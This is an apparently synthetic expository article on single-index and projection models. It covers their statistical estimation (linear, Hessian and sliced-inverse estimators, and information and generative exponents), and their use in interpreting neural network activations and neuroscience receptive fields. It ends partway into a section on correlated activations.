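# Single-index and projection models for interpreting neural network activations

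## What index and projection models are

Index and projection models are statistical models that replace a long list of numbers with one or a few weighted sums and predict an outcome from those sums alone. Statisticians and econometricians developed them from the 1970s onwards for regression problems with many input variables. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks now use the same constructions, often under other names. They face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a network produces thousands of correlated numbers for every word or image, none of them labeled.

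A neural network computes in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for one input is an *activation*. In a language model, each activation belongs to one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An activation with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the design behind current large language models, researchers often study the *residual stream*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a running vector to which each block of the network adds its output. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

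A *direction* w is a vector of length one in that space. The *projection* of an activation x along w is the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. Geometrically, it is the position along the line through w where a perpendicular from x meets that line. Reading a single coordinate of x is the special case where that coordinate has weight one and the rest have weight zero.

### One number in place of many

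Suppose x is an activation and y is some quantity of interest, such as whether a sentence is positive in tone. A *single-index model* is the assumption that

E[y | x] = g(w·x),

where the left side is the average of y over all cases with activation x. The activation enters only through one number, the index w·x. The *link function* g turns that number into a prediction, and it can have any shape: a straight line, an S-curve, a hump. Logistic regression is the version with the S-curve fixed in advance. In the general model nobody knows g beforehand, which is why Ichimura (1991), in *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models*, classes it as semiparametric. The unknowns are a finite list of weights plus an entire function.

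A *multi-index model* allows a few weighted sums of the input x. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write it as E[y | x] = g(Lx), where L is a matrix with r rows and r is usually much smaller than d, the dimension of x. The rows of L span the *index space*. They always take the smallest r that works, since otherwise L could include directions that make no difference to y.

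Different inputs can have the same projection. For example, let w = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has length one because 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. The projections of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2) onto w are 2 + 0 + 0, 0 + 2 + 0 and 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3, which all equal 2. The three points lie on the plane 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = 6, and g receives the same number for every point on that plane, so no link function, however complicated, can give them different predictions.

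The model therefore keeps position along w and discards position within the plane, which is two of the three dimensions. This loses no information about the average of y if that average is the same everywhere on the plane. But if y averages 0 at (3, 0, 0) and 1 at (0, 3, 0), the model with this w is false, and a more flexible curve will not fix it. Adding a second direction, v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, would fix it because the three points project to about 2.1, −2.1 and 0 along v, so a two-index model can predict a different average for each.

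Ichimura built an estimator on this geometry. Within a plane perpendicular to the correct direction, y varies only because of noise. If the direction is wrong, the true index also varies within the plane, which adds to the spread of y.

Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, used a stricter model, in which the whole distribution of y, not just its average, depends on x only through the projections. For example, let y = w·x + (v·x)ε, where ε is mean-zero noise independent of x. The average of y depends on x only through w·x, but its spread depends on v·x, so Li's space has two dimensions while the index space for the mean has one.

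### Why fewer dimensions help

An analyst could predict y at a point by averaging over nearby data, which assumes almost nothing about the shape of the relationship. This works well in one dimension and very badly in many, a problem called the *curse of dimensionality*. Friedman and Stuetzle (1980), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, illustrated it with data spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube. A neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each axis contains (0.1)¹⁰ of the sample, or one point in ten billion. To include 10% of the sample, a neighbourhood must cover about 80% of every axis, so the average is hardly local. With 1,000 dimensions, the same arithmetic gives 99.8% of every axis.

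Once the direction is known, the averaging happens along a line, where neighbours are plentiful however large d is. Bruna and Hsu put the number of samples needed in principle to find r directions with an error of ε at the order of dr/ε². This number grows in proportion to d, not exponentially. Practical algorithms can need far more samples, depending on the link function.

The saving comes entirely from the assumption that few directions matter. Friedman and Stuetzle conceded that their method has trouble with surfaces that vary equally in every direction. Li pointed out that the assumption no longer restricts the model when there are as many projections as inputs.

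The search for informative projections is older than the regression models. Joseph Kruskal experimented with the idea in the late 1960s, and Jerome Friedman and John Tukey named it *projection pursuit* in 1974. Friedman and Tukey had no response variable y and looked for projections in which the data fell into clusters. Friedman and Stuetzle (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 1981) added y and modelled it as a sum of smooth curves, each a function of one projection. *What is Projection Pursuit?* (Jones and Sibson, 1987) later set the early work by Kruskal, Friedman and Tukey in a more structured framework.

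Econometricians often had to work with an outcome that was a distorted version of a hidden quantity. One of Ichimura's examples is a firm's reported profit, which may differ systematically from its true profit. Ichimura credits the framework to David Brillinger and the name "single-index" to Thomas Stoker. He developed a way to estimate the weights without knowing the distortion, which appeared in drafts from 1985 and in a journal in 1993. Li's 1991 method handled several directions at once. Li also argued that finding the directions can matter more than finding the link function, at least early in an analysis, when the analyst mainly wants a simpler view of the data.

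### What the data can and cannot determine

Two analysts with unlimited data and the same correct model can still report different weights w, because doubling w and replacing the link function g(t) with g(t/2) leaves every prediction unchanged. Powell, Stock and Stoker observe in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients* that the link function can absorb any nonzero rescaling, so the weights are of interest only up to scale. The rescaling can also be negative, so −w with g(−t) fits exactly as well as w with g(t). Fixing the length of w at one therefore determines the scale but not the sign.

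The data thus identify a line through the origin, but not which way w points along it. Whether a high projection means positive sentiment depends on both w and g. Outside knowledge can determine the sign. In the binary choice models used in economics, the link is a cumulative probability, which never decreases, so the analyst can tell which way w points. Ichimura notes that the general single-index model does not use this information.

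Even the line can be identified only if the inputs vary enough. Suppose that x₃ equals x₁ + x₂ in every case. Then (2/3, 2/3, 1/3)·x equals x₁ + x₂, which is also what the weights (1, 1, 0) give, so two different lines make identical predictions on all available data. Bruna and Hsu rule out such cases with a condition on where the inputs can fall. It is enough, for example, that the possible values of x form an open convex set, so that x can move a little in every direction. Activations are strongly correlated, so approximate versions of this problem are a practical worry.

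With several directions there is a further ambiguity. As Li showed, the data can identify the space that the directions span, but not the individual directions within it, unless the analyst imposes more structure on the link function. Friedman and Stuetzle's test case shows why. They generated 200 observations of y = x₁x₂ plus noise, and their program returned one direction close to (0.71, 0.70), roughly the sum of the inputs, and another close to their difference. Nothing had gone wrong, because

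x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The pair "x₁ and x₂" and the pair "sum and difference" span the same plane and describe the same function. An analyst who requires perpendicular directions and a separate curve for each will always get the sum and difference, but only because of that choice of form. A good fit of a multi-index model is evidence only for the plane, so it doesn't justify attaching a concept to each direction a program prints out, tempting as that is in interpretability.

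### Modelling a neuron and modelling a layer

Interpretability researchers put these models to two quite different uses, and x and y change meaning between them.

One use is to find out what drives a single neuron. Here y is the neuron's activation and x is its input. An ordinary artificial neuron satisfies the model exactly. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the formula f(x) = φ(a·x + θ) = g(a·x). The neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant θ and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. The weights a give the direction, and the link g is φ shifted by θ. With the direction from the three-input example, θ = −1.5 and the common φ that replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron outputs 0.5 for (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2).

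Mathematicians call such functions *ridge functions* because they are constant along every direction perpendicular to a. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) treats a network with one hidden layer as a weighted sum of ridge functions, so the whole network is a multi-index model with at most as many directions as hidden neurons.

The single-index form is exact only for some neurons, and only as a function of their immediate inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that many modern language models use gated neurons, which have an additional matrix of gating weights. Such a neuron multiplies two quantities, each computed from its own weighted sum, so it needs a two-index model. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before passing it to a block, so the single-index form holds for the rescaled vector and not for the raw one. Zhang and colleagues leave this step out of their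 equations for simplicity. Finally, a neuron may depend on a great many directions in the network's original input, such as pixels or words, so a single-index model of the neuron as a function of that input is a hypothesis to test.

The other use is to find out what a layer encodes. Here x is the activation and y is a label from outside the network, such as the sentiment of a review or the colour of a piece on a game board. A model trained to predict such a label from activations is a *probe*. The architecture doesn't guarantee that one direction will be enough to predict the label, and a good fit shows only that the label is readable at that layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that whether later layers use this information is a separate question.

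The choice of label matters as much as the choice of direction. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model, trained on move records from the board game Othello, that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied. Linear probes for distinguishing black pieces from white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for distinguishing the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer. Black alternates between these two roles each turn, so a direction that identifies the current player's pieces points the wrong way for black about half the time. A researcher who tried only the colour probes could have wrongly concluded that the network did not encode the board linearly.

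### Distributed codes and superposition

A projection can recover a variable even if no neuron is dedicated to it. Suppose a network represents a variable s by adding s·(2/3, 2/3, 1/3) to the activations of three neurons. Each neuron on its own shows only a partial response to s, but projecting onto w = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) gives 4s/9 + 4s/9 + s/9, which is exactly s. This is a *distributed representation*, provided that each neuron also helps encode other variables. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, regards cases like this as trivial, because the code is a rotated version of one with a neuron per variable.

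Olah separates two further ideas that the word "distributed" often covers. In *composition*, a network represents an object by combining independent features, such as colour and shape, each with its own direction. Projections suit such codes well. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines the other idea, *superposition*, as representing more features than there are dimensions. Only three directions can be mutually perpendicular in three dimensions, so a fourth feature must overlap with at least one of the others.

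The overlap causes interference. If the network also adds a variable u along (1, 0, 0), the projection along w becomes s + 2u/3, so a reading of 2 could mean s = 2 with u absent, or u = 3 with s absent. With only these two variables, multiplying the second neuron's activation by 3/2 recovers s, because that activation is 2s/3 and doesn't depend on u. An exact correction like this exists for every feature as long as the features' directions are linearly independent, which is impossible once features outnumber dimensions. No collection of weighted sums can then recover every feature in every combination. Networks can still use more features than dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, and nonlinear filtering removes the interference. How many features this allows is an open question, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) looks for mathematical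 bounds on the number that a layer of d neurons can hold.

Olah warns that a linear probe can succeed even when a layer has no matching feature. If a layer has one neuron for red circles, another for red squares, another for blue circles and so on, a linear probe for "red" will succeed because it can add up the neurons for red shapes. Olah does not think such a layer has a "red" feature, since the probe creates one by combining neurons that the network keeps separate.

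### The linear representation hypothesis

An analyst can fit an index model to any data, whereas the *linear representation hypothesis* claims that networks themselves represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Part of its appeal comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the hypothesis in a 2022 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, and stressed that it is not a trivial claim. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version in which a hidden state h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025.

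It is less clear what would refute the linear representation hypothesis. Following Lewis Smith, Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't linear doesn't show that no features are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

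Lee and colleagues propose making the claim local by stating it for a given model, a place in that model, a feature, a distribution of inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance. The feature is linearly represented there if some weighted sums of the activation, plus constants, predict it with average error within the tolerance. This claim can be tested and found false, and it seems the right form for any particular finding, though it lacks the generality that made the original claim attractive.

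This claim is also narrower than the assumption behind a single-index model. For example, suppose a label is true whenever w·x is far from zero, on either side. The label depends on only one direction, so a single-index model can capture it with a U-shaped link. A linear classifier has only one threshold along that direction, so it misclassifies one of the two ends.

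## Estimating one direction from labelled examples

Suppose an analyst has n examples, each with an input x and a label y, and assumes that the average label for input x is g(w·x), where the direction w and the link g are both unknown. If the inputs have a suitable distribution, simple averages can give w without any estimate of g, even though how well a candidate direction fits the labels depends on the choice of g.

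### The linear estimator

The simplest of these averages multiplies each input by its label:

v̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the whole input vector of the i-th example. Inputs with large positive labels pull the average towards themselves, and inputs with negative labels push it away. Bruna and Hsu trace its use in single-index models to work by Brillinger in 1982.

To see why v̂ points along w, suppose that the coordinates of x are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. Write z for w·x, and split the input into a part along w and a remainder r perpendicular to it, so that x = zw + r. For these inputs r is independent of z and has mean zero. The average label depends only on z, so the remainder drops out:

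E[yx] = E[z g(z)] w + E[g(z)] E[r] = E[z g(z)] w.

*Stein's lemma* then turns the factor in front of w into something easier to interpret. The Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(z) = −zφ(z), so integration by parts gives E[z g(z)] = E[g′(z)]. The boundary terms vanish because the density falls so quickly. Therefore

E[v̂] = E[g′(z)] w.

The link affects the result only through its average slope. If the link never decreases and is not flat, its average slope is positive, so v̂ recovers the sign of w as well as the line w lies on.

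This result covers many yes/no labels. Let y be +1 when w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. The factor E[z g(z)] is then the average of |z|, about 0.80. If an annotator flips each label at random with probability η, the factor becomes 0.80(1 − 2η), which is 0.64 for 10% errors. These random errors shorten the average without changing its direction. When the two classes are the same size, v̂ with this coding is exactly half the difference between the class means.

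With n examples, each of the d − 1 coordinates perpendicular to w adds some noise to the estimate. The squared error relative to the squared length of the signal is of order d/n, so the number of examples needed is proportional to the dimension. For the link z³ with 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the typical angle between v̂ and w is about 7 degrees. If w is known to have only about s nonzero weights, a variant described by Bruna and Hsu needs on the order of s·log(2d/s) examples. For ten nonzero weights among 1,000, that is about 53, ignoring constant factors.

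### When the average slope is zero

The linear estimator works for g(z) = z³, because the slope 3z² averages 3. It fails for g(z) = z², because the slope 2z averages zero. In that case, an input x and its mirror image −x have the same label, so their contributions to the average cancel, and v̂ contains only noise however large the sample is.

Li proposed a method for such cases in 1992, *principal Hessian directions*. It uses the curvature of the link in place of its slope. For standardised inputs the steps are:

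1. For each example, form the d × d matrix xxᵀ − I, which holds the products of all pairs of coordinates, with one subtracted on the diagonal.
2. Average these matrices over the examples, using the labels as weights, to get M̂.
3. Take the eigenvector of M̂ whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude.

For any unit vector u, the number uᵀM̂u is the average of y((u·x)² − 1). It measures whether labels tend to be higher when u·x is far from zero in either direction. If u is perpendicular to w, the label is independent of u·x, so the expected value is zero. If u is w, the expected value is E[g(z)(z² − 1)], which equals E[g″(z)] by two applications of Stein's lemma. So the expected matrix is E[g″(z)] wwᵀ, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is w.

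The method works for z², whose average curvature is 2, but fails for z³, whose curvature 6z averages to zero, so neither estimator can replace the other.

The link g(z) = z³ − 3z defeats both. Its slope is 3z² − 3 and its curvature is 6z, and both average zero. Yet the label is an exact function of w·x, with no noise at all. Squaring the label before running the Hessian method solves the problem. The even moments of a standard Gaussian, from the second to the eighth, are 1, 3, 15 and 105, so

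E[y²(z² − 1)] = E[z⁸ − 7z⁶ + 15z⁴ − 9z²] = 105 − 105 + 45 − 9 = 36.

With y² as the weight, the matrix has an expected eigenvalue of 36 along w and zero in all other directions. Squaring the labels adds no data and discards their signs.

The Hessian method requires a strong condition on the inputs. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) states the method for normally distributed inputs. The calculation above shows how it can fail for other inputs. If the spread of u·x grows with the size of w·x, as it does in many heavy-tailed distributions, then labels that depend only on w·x are still related to (u·x)², and M̂ picks up directions that the label does not depend on.

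### Predicting the input from the label

Li's earlier method, *sliced inverse regression*, turns the regression around and asks what the average input looks like for a given label. An analyst who wants one direction would proceed as follows:

1. Standardise the inputs so that they have mean zero, variance one in every direction and no correlations.
2. Sort the examples by label and cut them into slices, for instance ten slices of equal size.
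3. Average the standardised inputs within each slice.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of these slice averages, weighting each slice by its share of the examples.
5. Take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and convert it back to the original coordinates by multiplying by the inverse square root of the input covariance.

The method requires a *linearity condition*. Among inputs with the same w·x, the average of any other projection must be a straight-line function of w·x. For standardised inputs, this means the remainder r averages zero at every value of z. If the label also depends on the input only through z, the average input for a given label is E[z | y] w. All the slice averages then lie on the line through w, apart from sampling noise.

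This condition is weaker than the one for the Hessian method because it restricts only the averages of r, not its spread. It is also enough for the linear estimator, whose derivation required only that the remainder average zero. Only elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids, satisfy it for every w. Ghojogh and colleagues repeat Li's argument that it usually holds approximately, since low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look Gaussian. This argument supports the condition for typical directions, but the direction an analyst is looking for may be atypical, for instance because it tracks a property that few inputs have.

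Slicing recovers w for z³ but fails for z², where a label of 4 is equally likely to come from z = 2 and z = −2, so every slice averages zero. It also succeeds for z³ − 3z without any squaring. A label above 2 requires z above 2, while a label slightly above zero usually comes from a z slightly below zero, because the curve slopes downwards there. These two relationships cancel exactly in the linear estimator, but slicing averages each range of labels separately.

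For z², an analyst can use *sliced average variance estimation*, which compares the variances within slices instead of the averages. In a slice with labels near 4, the projection w·x has variance near 4 instead of 1. This method again requires Gaussian inputs. If the labels are two classes, there are only two slice averages, and sliced inverse regression gives the same direction as the Fisher discriminant.

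### Information and generative exponents

The three links differ in how many averages an analyst must try before one is nonzero. The natural averages to try are E[y h_k(z)], where h_k is the *Hermite polynomial* of degree k. The first four, starting at k = 1, are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and they are all uncorrelated with one another when z is standard Gaussian, as are those of higher degree. The *information exponent* p is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E[y h_k(z)] is nonzero. It is 1 if the linear estimator works, and 2 if that fails but the Hessian method works. The link z³ − 3z is the third Hermite polynomial, so both methods fail and its exponent is 3.

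The squared-label example shows that p depends on how the analyst codes the label as well as on how the label relates to the input. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, therefore define the *generative exponent* k* as the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which E[h_k(z) | y] is nonzero with positive probability over y. They prove that k* equals the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve, so it never exceeds p.

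Squaring y lowers the exponent of z³ − 3z from 3 to 2, but a threshold lowers it to 1. If we replace y with 1 when it exceeds 2 and with 0 otherwise, the new label is 1 exactly when z exceeds 2. This is an increasing step function of z, so the linear estimator works and k* is 1. Damian and colleagues show that k* is at most 2 for every polynomial link, and equals 2 only for even polynomials such as z².

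The direction is much harder to estimate when the link is z²e^(−z²), which is outside that family and has generative exponent 4. Each label y below the link's maximum matches two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Under the Gaussian distribution of z, the average of z² given any label is exactly 1, the same as without a label. Knowing y therefore changes neither the mean nor the variance of z, so recoding the labels cannot make the linear or Hessian estimators work, and variances within slices contain no information about the direction.

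| Link | E[yz] | E[y(z² − 1)] | E[y²(z² − 1)] | Information exponent | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 3 | 0 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| z² | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 0 | 0 | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The generative exponent also covers labels whose average is the same at every input. Let y = zξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise independent of x. The average of y is zero at every input, so the information exponent is infinite and no method based on the average label can find w. But the average of y² at each input is z², so squaring the label gives a generative exponent of 2. The direction w is in Li's space for the whole distribution of y, but not in the index space for its mean.

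### How many examples an algorithm needs

The theoretical minimum number of examples is proportional to d, but this assumes enough computing time to try a fine grid of directions and keep the best. For algorithms that run in reasonable time, the exponents determine how many examples are needed.

Much of this theory concerns neural networks that learn from single-index data by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on a few examples. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath showed that the online version, which uses each example once, needs on the order of d examples when p = 1, d·log d when p = 2, and d^(p−1) when p is at least 3.

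Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain this rate with a short calculation in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*. A neuron's weights start in a random direction, whose overlap with w is about 1/√d. The part of the gradient along w is proportional to that overlap raised to the power p − 1, so it is initially small. The noise in the gradient has length about √d for one example and √(d/n) for an average of n. The averaged gradient therefore has an overlap with w of about √(n/d^p). This overlap must exceed 1/√d to improve on a random direction, so n must exceed d^(p−1). With d = 1,000 and the link z³ − 3z, that is a million examples, ignoring constants.

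Smoothing the error surface reduces the number of examples required to d^(p/2), or about 32,000 in the same case. No efficient method can do better if it uses labels only through averages of the form E[y h(x)]. The gradient of the squared error has this form, so researchers often treated the bound as a limit on gradient descent.

Using the same examples twice is enough to escape this limit. After a first step on an example, the network's response to it depends on its label y, so the gradient in the second step contains a nonlinear function of y, much as if an analyst had recoded the label by hand. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that a two-layer network trained this way needs about d^(k*−1) examples, or about d if k* is 1 or 2. Any polynomial link can therefore be learned with nearly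 the fewest examples possible. They also trained a network with 1,024 neurons on the third Hermite polynomial. Repeated steps on one fixed set of roughly d examples reduced the test error, while online training with on the order of d² examples failed to find even a rough direction.

In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) showed that reusing examples helps only if the first step is large enough. With small steps, the nonlinear terms are too weak to help and the requirement returns to d^(p−1). They also obtained the improvement without reusing examples, by updating the network's output weights with a large step before updating the first layer. This introduces the squared label, the same recoding that made the Hessian method above work.

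Damian and colleagues proved that two broad classes of algorithm need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is at least 2, and gave a method that achieves this rate. The first class consists of algorithms that see the data only through approximate averages of functions of x and y. The second consists of algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, and extending the bound from these to all efficient algorithms relies on a conjecture. Some noise-free problems are known exceptions, because algebraic methods can exploit periodic patterns in the link.

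For z²e^(−z²), the rate d^(k*/2) is d², compared with d³ for the training method that Lee, Oko and colleagues analysed. Chen and colleagues closed this gap for neural networks. They perturb the weights of a two-layer network in many random ways and average the resulting gradients, which strengthens the signal. For every generative exponent k*, their method needs about d^(k*/2) or d examples, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with z²e^(−z²), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as d², as their theorem predicts. If w has only s nonzero weights, with s much smaller than √d, a version of the method needs about s^(k*) examples. The theorem shows what gradient methods can do with a specially designed training procedure, but it doesn't describe how networks ordinarily train.

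These rates describe how the number of examples needed grows with d, but constants and noise can still matter greatly. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy label noise can make symmetric links much harder for efficient algorithms even when the generative exponent looks favourable. For an increasing link, such as a yes/no label that becomes more likely as w·x grows, both exponents are 1. The main worry in that case is the input distribution, which the theory assumes is Gaussian. Physiologists had to deal with this issue long before anyone defined these exponents.

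### From spike-triggered averages to natural stimuli

A neuron in the visual system responds to light with brief electrical pulses, or *spikes*. To find out which pattern drives it, an experimenter can show random images and average the ones that came just before a spike. The result is called the *spike-triggered average*. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek trace this approach to de Boer and Kuyper's 1968 work. Let x be the image and let y be 1 if a spike follows and 0 otherwise. The spike-triggered average is the average of y·x divided by the fraction of images that led to a spike, so it is the linear estimator on a different scale.

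The spike-triggered average works for a *simple cell*, which fires when the image matches one pattern of light and dark bars closely enough. A *complex cell* also fires when the light and dark bars change places, so its spike-triggered average is zero for the same reason as with z². For these cells, physiologists turned to the *spike-triggered covariance*, which subtracts the covariance of all images from the covariance of the images before spikes. Apart from a correction for the mean, this difference is the matrix M̂ of the Hessian method divided by the spike rate.

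Both tools have the weaknesses of their statistical counterparts. Samengo and Gollisch (2012) point out in *Spike-triggered covariance* that the original covariance method is guaranteed to be consistent only for Gaussian stimuli. Experimenters have therefore often used white noise, in which each pixel varies independently. Weng, Clark and colleagues (2024) note in *Time-varying generalized linear models* that white noise gives unbiased weights. But neurons may respond differently to natural images. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* describes natural stimuli as strongly correlated and asymmetric.

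Correlation between inputs is easier to correct for than non-Gaussianity. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the linear estimator points along Σw, and multiplying by the inverse of Σ recovers the direction of w. This correction can fail for other distributions, even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose a neuron fires whenever z exceeds 1, where z is standard Gaussian. Let a second, irrelevant coordinate of the stimulus be (z² − 1)/2 plus independent noise with variance ½. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and both have variance one, so the correction changes nothing. Among stimuli that cause a spike, however, z averages 1.53 and the irrelevant coordinate averages 0.76. The spike-triggered average therefore points 27 degrees away from the true direction, even with unlimited data.

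Sharpee and colleagues measured the bias in a realistic setting. They simulated a simple cell with a known pattern and showed it 30 × 30 pixel patches of natural scene photographs. To exclude sampling noise in the neuron's response, they computed the spike-triggered average from the exact firing probabilities. After the correction for correlations, the average's overlap with the true pattern was only about 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement.

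### Maximally informative dimensions

The remedy that Sharpee and colleagues proposed, *maximally informative dimensions*, makes no assumption about the shape of the stimulus distribution. For a candidate direction v, it compares two histograms of the projection v·x, one for all stimuli and one for stimuli that led to a spike. If v is irrelevant and unrelated to the relevant direction, the two histograms look alike. The method measures their difference by the *single-spike information*,

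I(v) = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the fraction of all stimuli in bin i and qᵢ is the fraction of spikes in that bin. It then searches for the v that makes I(v) largest. No projection can carry more information about a spike than the full stimulus does, and the true direction reaches that limit if the neuron depends on only one.

On the simulated simple cell, with about 50,000 spikes, the overlap rose to 0.92. Another test used a simulated auditory neuron and recordings of English and Russian prose. The spike-triggered averages from the two languages differed from each other and from the true pattern, because the sounds had different correlations, but the most informative directions nearly coincided. An analyst who doesn't know the true direction can also compare estimates from different inputs, since an estimate that changes with the inputs is probably picking up some of their structure.

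A high information score is weak evidence on its own. For a simulated complex cell whose response depended on two directions, the best single direction captured about 60% of the information per spike. But a random direction was also likely to capture that much, because natural images are strongly correlated.

The method can handle two or three directions at once, but the number of histogram bins grows exponentially with the number of directions. Fitzgerald, Rowekamp and colleagues (2011), in *Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models*, compared methods on another simulated complex cell, this one with two relevant directions and natural images as stimuli. The overlap between the estimated and true planes was 0.98 for maximally informative dimensions and 0.77 for the spike-triggered covariance. With six relevant directions, the covariance method's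 overlap was only 0.29, and they did not try maximally informative dimensions because the search would have needed too much data.

### The remedy as a likelihood

*The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction* (Williamson, Sahani and Pillow, 2015) proves that maximally informative dimensions is the same as fitting a *linear-nonlinear-Poisson model* by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This model projects the stimulus onto a direction, passes the result through a link to get a firing rate, and draws the number of spikes in each time bin from a Poisson distribution with that rate. The equivalence is not obvious, because maximally informative dimensions only compares histograms and so seems to involve no model.

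To prove this, suppose there are N stimuli and S spikes in total, and let the link be constant within each histogram bin. For a given direction, the maximum-likelihood rate in bin i is the number of spikes divided by the number of stimuli in that bin, which is (S/N)(qᵢ/pᵢ). The Poisson log-likelihood is the sum over stimuli of the spike count times the logarithm of the rate, minus the sum of the rates and a term that depends only on the spike counts. The maximum-likelihood rates sum to S for every direction, so the only part that varies with direction is S·Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). This is S times the single-spike information, apart from the base of the logarithm, so the same direction maximises both the likelihood and the information.

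Earlier work had shown this only in the limit of very short time bins, but the proof holds for time bins of any length and any amount of data. It also shows that the method estimates a link, because the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ equals the link up to a scale factor. The link therefore has as many free parameters as the histogram has bins, and using too many bins will overfit. In a simulation with 1,000 stimuli and 200 spikes, the information estimated with 80 bins was, at its peak, more than 1.5 times the true value.

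The equivalence shows that the information measure implicitly assumes Poisson noise. Real neurons need not follow a Poisson distribution, and in a short time bin a neuron may fire at most once. The absence of a spike is then informative too, but single-spike information leaves it out. For neurons that rarely fire, Williamson and colleagues derived that the lost fraction of the total information is at least half the probability of a spike in a time bin. They conjectured that this bound holds in general, in which case the loss would be at least 10% if one bin in five contains a spike.

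They then constructed neurons on which the method fails. One fires at most once per bin, and its firing is increased along one direction and suppressed along another. The suppressive direction carries 13% more information, yet the method selects the other, an error of 90 degrees. Another neuron fires exactly once at strongly negative projections, and either zero or two times with equal probability at strongly positive ones. Its mean spike count is one at every projection, so the single-spike information is zero in every direction and the estimate never converges. The same problem arises with y = zξ, where only the spread of the label depends on the direction. Maximising a likelihood that gives each spike count its own probability recovers the direction.

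In a third example, the stimuli lie on a half-circle and the probability of a spike rises steadily from one end to the other. Williamson and colleagues report a bias of 16 degrees that remains with unlimited data. They attribute it to the neglect of silences, but the limited number of histogram bins must also contribute, because the correct projection identifies every point on the half-circle and so no other direction can have higher exact single-spike information. If the average count varies along a single direction, the wrong noise model makes the estimate less precise, but with a flexible enough link and enough data the estimate should still converge to that direction.

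Williamson and colleagues designed these neurons to exaggerate the problem and did not expect such large differences in typical recordings. They extended the equivalence to any distribution of spike counts, so each likelihood has a matching information measure. They regard the choice between them as an empirical question of which model describes the neuron's spiking more accurately.

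## Choosing a direction when activations are correlated

Two simple estimators can give a direction for a yes/no concept. The *mean difference* Δμ is the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average activation of examples without it. The *Fisher discriminant* also accounts for how activations vary within each class. It is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Σ_W is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. Both estimators would give the same direction if the activation coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance within each class.

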